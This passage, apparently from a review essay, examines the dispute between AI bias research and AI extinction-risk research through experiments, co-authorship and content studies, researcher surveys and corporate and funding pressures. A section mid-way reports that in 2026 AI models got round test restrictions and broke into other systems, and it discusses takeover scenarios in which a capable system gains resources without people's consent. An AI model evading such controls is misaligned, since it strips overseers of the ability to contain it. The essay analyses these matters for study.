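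The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The experiments also left out the scarcity that the argument depends on. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

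### Attention from governments and developers

US state governments appear to still consider bias. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares 65 documents that classify AI risks with the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 61% |
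| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

In these reports, concern about extinction has not pushed bias aside. Nor do the figures show that bias is distracting the states from loss of control, since a committee may have left out rogue AI because it thought the idea far-fetched or outside a state's powers. The researchers also counted any mention, however brief, and found that the reports generally discussed benefits in more depth than risks.

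Model developers have also been giving bias more attention. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that discrimination and toxicity made up over 44% of the risks that developers reported in 2024, more than double the share in 2022, over a period when public warnings about extinction became common. The same two problems accounted for 27% of the harms recorded in news reports, slightly more than failures of AI system safety, at 24%. Listing a risk takes little effort, though, so the increase doesn't show that anyone did more to fix these problems.

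Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, and give examples from politics. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but readers can check the examples.

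None of this evidence can show what would have happened without the warnings. Attention to bias might have grown faster. The Trump administration has since begun dismantling Biden's AI policies, but Migineishvili and colleagues report that it described them as barriers to innovation, a reason unrelated to extinction.

### Whether companies benefit

Warnings of extinction could help AI companies by making their products sound powerful, letting executives appear responsible, and drawing regulators' attention to systems that do not exist yet. Heads of AI companies signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

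Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics signed it too, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, because frightened voters demand regulation. They also doubt that the warnings attracted investors. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth.

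Companies also disagree with one another. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press in 2023 that talk of extinction was harmful to practical policy. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also argued for focusing on current problems. If executives who warn of extinction are serving their companies, executives who call such warnings a distraction may be doing the same, and neither motive is evidence of how large the risk is.

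### Gebru on existential risk

Gebru is one of the best-known critics of existential-risk claims. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that such claims were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She said technology leaders were marketing their products as "superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

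The following month, she gave more of her reasons in a podcast that Duran published. In her view, the billionaires who fund AI are telling the public that it will bring utopia if the billionaires control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She thought they had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defence contracts and because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Gebru was applying the word "rhetoric" to warnings about extinction, and people have used the same word against bias research.

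She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Like Hinton's remark on CNN, his answer ranks dangers by their worst outcome without accounting for its likelihood.

Her worry about self-regulation has some support. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards in late September 2026. Companies can ignore voluntary standards more easily than laws. To establish capture, though, someone would have to compare what the companies lobbied for with the rules they got.

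Even proven capture would not mean that the danger is overblown. Smoke alarm companies profit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. A critic who wants to show that the risk is exaggerated has to offer a lower estimate or find a step in the argument that fails, and Gebru's points about money and control do neither. She tells reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist", and when they ask how she knows, she says they are asking the wrong person. She is right that people who make an extraordinary claim should have to support it. But most safety researchers claim that companies are trying to build such a machine and might succeed, not that one already exists.

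### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru has also criticised the ideas behind the warnings. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They place both those who promise utopia and those who predict extinction in this tradition.

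One objection is that an idea's history does not show whether it is true. An astronomer with repellent politics can still be right about an asteroid. The label also covers people who want opposite things, since some transhumanists want AI as soon as possible and many effective altruists want to slow it down. It also explains Hinton's views poorly, because he said he had changed his mind about the reasoning abilities of the systems he had spent his life studying.

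The paper's argument about testing is stronger. Engineers can test a product against its purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no definite purpose to test against. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building AI for specific tasks. People can accept this advice whatever they think of the seven movements, and many safety researchers share the concern about testing.

### AI systems that get past their limits

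By August 2026, AI companies had publicly reported that their models had got round restrictions in tests and broken into other systems. David Krueger, a safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said this was "what we should expect" from the way companies build AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). He said nobody knew how to build AI safely, and he wants governments to stop it from growing in computing power and complexity. His proposal would be strange marketing for the industry, because it would stop companies from making their main product more powerful.

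Gebru objects to describing such incidents as models "going rogue". In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes on Mastodon, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and builders need permits before they start.

She is right about responsibility, since calling a model rogue can make its developer sound like a bystander. But the comparison leaves out that a model, unlike a bridge, can search for ways around a safety barrier. Engineers also study how a bridge failed so that the next one will stand, and for AI that means studying how models get past their limits.

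Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about what they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only because people are careless or malicious, so society should deal with those failings instead of studying takeovers. They reply that nobody can tell which kinds of carelessness are dangerous without studying how a takeover might happen. And if every possible accident counts as human frailty, the argument is true by definition and offers no guidance.

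A more direct argument for calling the danger overblown is that people would have many chances to prevent it. For it to happen, they would have to build a superintelligent system, automate the economy, give the system access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about such a system was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are unreliable, because a system that outperforms people at planning and persuasion could get money, allies and access without their informed consent. If so, the best chance to prevent the danger is when people decide whether to build the system.

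The incidents of 2026 weaken the idea that people can rely on the later safeguards, since models got past limits that developers had set on purpose. But breaking out of a test is far less than taking over a country or killing everyone. The incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet depend on their own controls, and much weaker evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Gebru's "overblown" may still be a fair description of the most confident predictions of doom, but not of the claim that AI systems can escape control.

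### People who take both seriously

Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press in 2023 that AI's dangers, "the short-term ones, the long-term ones", were very serious. O'Brien notes that Bengio had warned about biased datasets, unemployment and automated weapons for years before he joined the call for a six-month pause. In 2019 he also signed the letter defending the audit of Amazon's face software. Unlike Hinton and LeCun, he had never taken a job at a technology giant, so it is hard to argue that his warnings served an employer.

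In 2023 the executive committee of FAccT published a statement on AI harms that more than 250 people signed. It mentioned biased algorithms that deny people life-saving health care and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. It urged policymakers to use existing tools, saying "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future". Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji signed it, as did Krueger, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people could control a superintelligent system. The statement did not mention extinction, so people could sign it without changing how they ranked the dangers.

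## What paper counts, collaboration data and surveys show about the field

Researchers from both communities signed the FAccT statement of 2023, but writing a paper together takes far more time than signing a statement. Records of who writes with whom, and of what they write, are therefore better evidence of how researchers treat one another than joint statements or famous quarrels.

### Who writes papers with whom

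Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and safety, held between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers in three steps:

1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". This left 11,831.
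2. A language model read each title and abstract and discarded papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442.
3. They labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety words counted as safety, one with only ethics words as ethics, and the rest as mixed. Authors got their labels from the papers they had written.

The two fields were about the same size, with 2,959 ethics papers, 2,874 safety papers and 609 mixed ones. "Ethics" here covers privacy, deepfakes and copyright as well as bias.

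Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same community. They used this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. If authors labeled purely safety or purely ethics had paired up at random, about 51% of their collaborations would have stayed within one community.

To check that the result was not due to chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network. In one, they kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but assigned the collaborators at random. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either randomised kind, so it doesn't merely reflect the sizes of the two groups or a few people with very many co-authors.

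Some of the measured homophily may come from how researchers were labeled, and comparing the network with shuffled labels doesn't rule this out. Suppose two researchers write two fairness papers together and nothing else. Both get the ethics label from those same papers, so their collaboration counts as one between two ethics researchers. Shuffling the labels breaks up such matches, so the real network would show more homophily than the shuffled ones even if nobody cared which community a partner came from. A fairer test would label each researcher in a pair using only the papers written without the other.

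The 83.1% figure also does not show mixed authors as a separate group, though they made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, whom the network analysis covers. According to the paper, 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. These figures fit with the 83.1% only if every collaboration counted was between authors labelled safety or ethics. In that case, for every 100 collaborations across the divide, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within one side. The calculation therefore either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors in the network.

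The divide looks less sharp by another measure. Roytburg and Miller counted the pairs of authors linked by a chain of five or fewer collaborations. Such chains linked 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community. The last figure is lower than the 21.5% expected if the community labels were assigned at random, which supports the idea of a divide. But ethics researchers were linked to one another less often than to safety researchers.

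Roytburg and Miller call the links between the communities fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains that cross the divide. But the figure is still 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network.

They suggest two disagreements behind the divide. One is the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The other is an engineer's complaint that ethics researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without specifying what anyone should change in a model. Co-authorship data can't show whether either explanation is right, because people also choose co-authors who work in the same building, have the same funder or know the same methods.

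### Papers that respond to the other community

Contact between researchers does not show whether they engage with each other's work, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of papers. Its 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES up to July 2025. Its 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and include preprints, which Roytburg and Miller excluded.

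A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" is how far it combines both fields' concerns. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high on each scale divides the papers into four types. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
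|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% (24) | 2.7% (48) |
| Bridging | High | High | 1.2% (21) | 2.1% (38) |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% (26) | 0.3% (6) |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged and only 32 were confrontational. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

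The model's scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked them by scoring 272 papers themselves. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

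The check also covered all 172 papers that the model had first placed in a rare type, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 it had classified as disengaged. If the model had misclassified just 2% of those 3,300, it would have missed about 67 rare-type papers, compared with the 163 that ended up in those types. An error of that size would change the balance among the rare types, but more than 90% of papers would still be disengaged.

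### Is silence a form of dismissal?

Published AI safety and AI ethics papers omit the other field far more often than they dismiss it. Only six safety papers, or about one in 300, confronted AI ethics, and even those may criticize it rather than dismiss it. One of the ethics papers in the confrontational group, for example, argues that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is a criticism that evidence can support or weaken.

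Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but their scores can't show whether an author refused. A paper on how often dictation software mishears regional accents gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions loss of control, as does a proof about reward functions that never mentions bias, even though neither author has rejected anything. Most papers in any science ignore most of the neighbouring sciences, and without a count for another pair of fields, nobody can say whether 95.4% is unusually high.

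Leaving out other research is a fault when that research would change a paper's conclusion. Suppose a safety team builds a filter for toxic text and reports that it blocks 95% of abuse. Earlier research, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, found that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. If the team leaves this out, it has overlooked a drawback of its own method, whether or not it looks down on the researchers who discovered it. An ethics paper makes the same mistake if it recommends publishing a model for the sake of accountability but ignores safety research on how people might misuse it.

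In the study, papers in the three rarer types mentioned discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42% to 50%, compared with 35%), but less often involved work on methods for making systems fairer (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so they are only a hint that researchers who discuss the other field are more willing to cite bias than to work on it.

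Papers are also a poor source of evidence about contempt. LeCun's dispute with Gebru took place on Twitter, Domingos wrote in a magazine, and Google's objections to "Stochastic Parrots" circulated by email. Reviewers' reports, where a dismissal could end a project, are mostly confidential. Most AI researchers belong to neither the safety nor the ethics community, so a count of how those communities' papers treat each other provides little evidence of how the rest of the field receives work on bias.

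### What influential papers value

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences by hand and marked every quality the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working on new data) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

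They also recorded how each paper explained its purpose. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need. Another 17 named one without showing how the work would help, 11 gave some justification, and 4 gave a rigorous one. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible negative effects, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

The most cited papers show what the field rewards, but they may not be typical. Many present general methods whose uses were hard to foresee, and a paper on faster training may omit discrimination because it is outside the paper's subject. The newest of them date from 2019, before NeurIPS introduced the ethics requirements that Domingos objected to. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) cites several studies of such requirements, which found that authors often skipped the required statements or filled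 them with the benefits of their work.

Birhane and colleagues also make a more disputable argument, that researchers define values such as performance and efficiency in ways that concentrate power among the already powerful. Efficiency can work the other way, since a small university can afford to run a cheaper model. The pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained (a kappa of 0.45), though they agreed well on whether it discussed harm (0.79). A reader can accept the finding that 98 papers did not discuss harm without accepting the theory about power.

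These counts also bear on the charge that bias researchers assert harm without measuring it. Of the 32 influential papers that appealed to a need in society, 17 did not justify the connection, so unsupported claims about social effects are common outside bias research too. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine-learning researchers routinely make such claims and nobody holds them to account. One example is a paper that presents face recognition as a "convenient and non-intrusive" way to identify people. An accuracy score doesn't show that it is either. Kou and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate an argument, so the paper doesn't show how often this happens. The failings of other researchers also don't excuse the bias papers that Blodgett and colleagues criticised.

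Larger studies have used software instead of human readers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, one of which combined fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Computer-vision abstracts stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as the influential papers did. In AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Authors seem to have become more explicit about values in general, so a rise in any single value is weak evidence of new priorities. Birhane and colleagues had found that the automatic methods they tried missed subtly expressed values, and word lists probably do too.

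Markus and colleagues examined 101,919 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and a classifier to decide whether the question concerned society. About 12% of the questions did, with no clear trend over the decade. The category includes health care and misinformation as well as fairness, so the share devoted to bias must be smaller. The sample probably overstates how much AI research concerns society, because one of the four subject areas it drew on was "Computers and Society".

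Their main finding is that teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers wrote a growing share of the sentences that expressed a social or ethical concern, from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. The share written by teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Some of that fall could come from the labelling, since a sociologist who publishes mostly at computing conferences counts as a computer scientist. Even so, the figures don't fit the claim that outsiders are imposing politics on a technical field. They fit better with the opposite complaint, recorded in Weinberg's survey of critiques, that computer scientists reduce social questions to technical ones.

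### What AI researchers worry about

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), analyses 4,260 responses from people in at least 92 countries. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, some into more than one. The table shows the four most common worries and four others that bear on the dispute over bias and loss of control.

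| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise how few researchers put existential risk first, and present this as a corrective to the attention it gets. The same table shows that few put bias first either. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how the categories are grouped. Bias and inequality together come to at most 8.3%, while existential risk, alignment and control, and superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) together come to at most 9.4%.

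Each person in this survey could name only one worry, so the low rank of bias doesn't mean that researchers consider it minor. Someone who named misuse might have put bias second. Almost everyone surveyed agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women agreed more strongly than men.

Women were also about twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% and 4%). Only 18% of the respondents were women. If half had been, and each sex had answered in the same proportions, about 6% of respondents would have named bias. The share of women in the field therefore affects how often bias is named, but it doesn't explain why most researchers of either sex named something else.

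The response rate was 7.6%, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. Respondents also answered two years before AI companies reported that their models had broken out of tests, so worries about control may have grown since.

Specialists in AI risk don't put bias at the top either. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the period to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Discrimination was not in the top five. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading risk got only about twice that. The panel did single out health care as highly vulnerable to discrimination, and the best-documented case of harm from a biased system occurred there.

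The developers' lists in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* differ again, with discrimination and toxicity ahead of every other kind of risk. Bias may be the problem people think of first when they have to write down what could go wrong with a model, but not the one that worries them most.

### The consensus letter of 2025

The open letter *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* appeared in March 2025, as the Trump administration was reversing federal policies on AI bias, and has over 200 signatures. It makes the empirical claim that AI "can exacerbate bias and discrimination in society" and the policy claim that governments need to enact "appropriate guardrails and governance" to identify and reduce the harm. It adds that researchers are still working on solutions.

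The first claim is modest, because "can" means only that it sometimes happens. The hospital software that passed over sicker Black patients is enough to prove it, even without the signatures. The letter does not say that most AI systems discriminate, that bias is the greatest danger of AI or that any particular fairness metric is correct. The second claim is a judgement about policy. Someone could accept all the evidence on bias and still think existing discrimination law is sufficient.

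The wording is modest enough that people who disagree about much else could sign it. Gebru and Buolamwini did, and so did Bengio, who also warns about losing control of AI. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University signed too. She co-authored PULSE, the tool that turned an image of Obama into a white man, and had argued that ProPublica's regression on COMPAS mishandled age. She disputed one of the field's most famous findings but still accepted that the general problem is real.

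Every signatory either had a doctorate or was affiliated with an academic institution, but the list can't show how many researchers agree. Nobody recorded how many people saw the letter and declined to sign, and there was no place to sign against it. If 1,000 researchers read it and 200 signed, the other 800 might think it false, or they might agree but be busy. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had written recent AI papers when they compiled their mailing list. Two hundred names is about 0.1% of that number, and many of the signatories work in law or the social sciences instead. A few hundred opponents could produce an equally long list.

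Some of the signatories explained their aims to Hendrix (2025) in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, recalled that a decade earlier even reporters had told him bias in AI was "not a real thing". Emma Pierson of Berkeley wanted to establish that concern about bias is neither radical nor partisan, and said the concern included possible bias against conservatives in language models. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell said they wrote the letter as a practical tool for people who have to defend the subject, such as grant panelists, advisers to state legislators and reviewers of academic papers.

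If a grant reviewer says that bias in AI is imaginary, citing the letter quickly shows that many qualified people disagree, though citing the hospital study would be better. But the letter's 200 signatures don't answer a reviewer who objects that a paper's sample is too small. Using them that way would repeat the mistake of LeCun's defender who thought a Turing Award settled what had caused PULSE's bias.

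Measuring agreement would require asking a random sample of AI researchers about each of the letter's two claims separately, with the option to disagree. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues comes closest. Its respondents could reject the idea that regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups, and hardly any did. Even with a 7.6% response rate, the survey is better evidence of broad support than the letter's list of names. However, asking regulators to consider those effects is a milder demand than asking governments for new rules.

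## How research leaders, employers and governments shape what gets studied

Even if most AI researchers accept that bias matters, a few people decide much of what everyone else can study. Senior scientists review papers, hire staff and write conference rules. Employers decide what their researchers may publish, and governments pay for much academic research. Someone in one of these positions who thinks bias research is political or minor could reduce how much of it gets done without refuting any of it. The best evidence on whether leaders have this influence comes from outside AI.

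### A famous name on a paper

In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues tested how an author's fame affects reviewers. They used a finance manuscript by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, one of his former doctoral students. Google Scholar listed more than 54,000 citations for Smith and 42 for Inoua, according to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*.

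The two authors submitted the manuscript to the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance, and the team asked about 3,300 researchers to review it. The reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

| Author shown to the reviewer | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith only | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua only | 65% |

More people agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. Reviewers who volunteer because of a famous name may be kinder than others, so the team also took people who had accepted an anonymous invitation and randomly chose which name, if any, appeared on their copy.

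If two reviewers decided independently and the editor published a paper only when neither recommended rejection, this manuscript would be published 59% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's.

The experiment used one manuscript at one journal, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The experiment also can't show which reviewers judged the paper correctly. A reviewer who can't check every step might reasonably give some weight to an author's record, but that hardly justifies a gap of 42 percentage points.

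A bigger limit for bias research is that the experiment measured how Smith's name affected reviews of his own paper, not whether a famous scientist's low opinion of a subject hurts other people's papers on it. An editor could test this by showing some reviewers a Turing Award winner's remark that bias is a minor problem, showing others nothing, and comparing their verdicts on the same bias paper. No such experiment appears to exist. Many AI conferences also hide authors' names from reviewers, which should weaken the effect that Huber and colleagues found, although a reviewer may already have seen the paper online.

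### After a star scientist dies

Leaders can also affect who enters a subject. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent scientist died prematurely, comparing them with similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive. Early deaths make a better test than retirements because they usually have nothing to do with the state of the research, while a scientist may retire when a subject is running out of ideas.

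An earlier version of the study, from 2015, covered 452 scientists. After a star died, the star's collaborators published far fewer articles in the star's area, while outsiders published 8.6% more on average. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a living leader in a field. They found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all kept outsiders away, and that newcomers entered only the areas less hostile to outside ideas. These findings are relevant to bias research, which brings law, sociology and philosophy into a computing field.

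But a death removes a scientist's opinions, grants, laboratory and help to collaborators all at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of what the scientist had said about rival ideas. A star who never dismissed anyone could still deter newcomers who assumed the best questions were taken. The fall in collaborators' articles also shows that leaders keep some lines of work going, so a leader who takes an interest in bias could increase research on it.

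AI research may work differently from the life sciences. An outsider can audit a product cheaply, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Studies that need a company's records or a lot of computing power are harder for outsiders, whoever leads the field.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a remark by LeCun, Hinton or any other leading AI scientist changed how many people worked on bias. Doing so would require counts of papers on bias before and after the remark, and similar counts for a subject the scientist had not mentioned. Markus and colleagues found that the share of AI papers with a question about society stayed near 12% from 2014 to 2024. That is evidence against a large swing in either direction, but their category is so broad that research on bias could have halved or doubled without changing that share much.

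### Permission to publish

Employers can shape research more directly than through reputation. Besides ordering the withdrawal of Gebru's paper, Google added a general review of "sensitive topics" in 2020, according to internal documents Reuters described that December. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Bias researchers can hardly avoid these subjects, because a test that compares groups has to sort people into those groups.

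Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told researchers writing about recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned that such software could promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said the software could promote accurate information and fairness. The two versions are better evidence of company influence than staff complaints, because they show what changed.

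Google said that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Some of these concerns are reasonable, since a lawyer may have to stop a paper that reveals customers' data, but a public relations department has no comparable reason to change a finding.

Google also pointed out that it had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Dividing the three cases by 200 would not give a rate of interference, because Reuters did not see the reviews of every paper. Even a full set of reviews would not cover studies that nobody began. Suppose 40 researchers have ideas for papers on face analysis, 20 drop theirs because they expect trouble, and Google approves the other 20 without changes. The records would show no interference, even though the rule had halved the number of papers.

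### Company ethics teams

Companies can lay off the bias researchers they employ. Twitter had a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. In 2021 the team published a test showing that the company's photo-cropping software somewhat favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter then stopped using the software to crop most photos. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the next month he laid off about half the staff, including nearly all of that team.

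Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. Platformer reported in March 2023 that a reorganisation had cut the team to about seven and layoffs had then eliminated it. In a recording that Platformer obtained, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

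The recording links the reorganisation to what Microsoft's leaders wanted, so it is evidence that a leader's priorities can affect a team. It does not show that they thought bias unimportant. Microsoft kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI, and all three companies were also cutting jobs in other departments. Cost-cutting alone could explain the loss of ethics researchers if a company dismissed the same share of them as of its whole staff. It does not fully explain the losses at Twitter, where the ethics team was cut much more heavily than the average department.

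Companies have also closed teams that study problems other than bias. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved a team it had set up to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. Pressure to move quickly and limit costs can hinder both kinds of research.

Researchers who lose their jobs may continue their work elsewhere, as Gebru did at DAIR, but they no longer have access to the company's systems and records. Outsiders could have tested Twitter's photo cropping by uploading pictures, but the hospital study depended on data that few outsiders see. There appears to be no count of the bias studies that companies or former employees abandoned after these closures.

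### Company money for academic research

Companies also pay for research they don't carry out themselves. In March 2019, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research, announced a programme with Amazon called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. Each partner planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the project budgets it lists include only NSF's share.

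Two months before the announcement, Amazon had attacked Raji and Buolamwini's audit of its face software. A company can sincerely dispute one study while supporting the subject, but it can also improve its reputation by funding research that doesn't test its products. NSF chose the winning projects, so Amazon couldn't reject an awkward proposal. But Amazon could still decide whether the programme would exist, and applicants who hoped for company money later might have avoided annoying it.

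*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those with traceable funding had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison shows how an industry can use funding to protect itself, but counting who received money can't establish that anyone changed a question or a result.

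A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly lost. The two groups should be much alike, so if the winners later published fewer criticisms of the company, the money would be a likely reason. The study would need the company's or NSF's scores for the losing applications.

Public funding was also limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* put NSF's programmes focused on trustworthy AI, including the fairness programme, at around $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of the almost $800 million for AI research as a whole. Some of the rest may have funded fairness work within broader projects, so this share is a minimum.

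### NeurIPS impact statements

Leaders can also use their power to encourage work on bias. In 2020, the organisers of NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement on its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible effects on society, good or bad. They also allowed the conference to reject papers on ethical grounds. Domingos was arguing against this policy when he wrote about militant liberals.

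The organisers received more than 9,000 submissions, sent 13 to ethics reviewers and rejected four for ethical reasons, which is fewer than one in 2,000 submissions. A few rejections can still have a wider effect if authors avoid subjects they expect to cause trouble, as Google's researchers might have done. But these numbers aren't evidence that politics decided which papers got in.

The rule changed what authors wrote, since hardly any of the earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read had mentioned possible negative effects. It probably had less effect on what people studied, because an author can write a paragraph about society after the research is finished. Markus and colleagues cite evidence that authors often skipped even that. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included an item on whether authors had discussed possible harms.

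A rule would have to apply earlier to change the research itself. If a funder asks for a test of error rates by group before it pays for a new medical program, the researchers can still collect suitable data. By the time a conference asks, the program is finished, and the researchers may only be able to admit that they didn't collect that data.

### "Ideological bias" at the US standards institute

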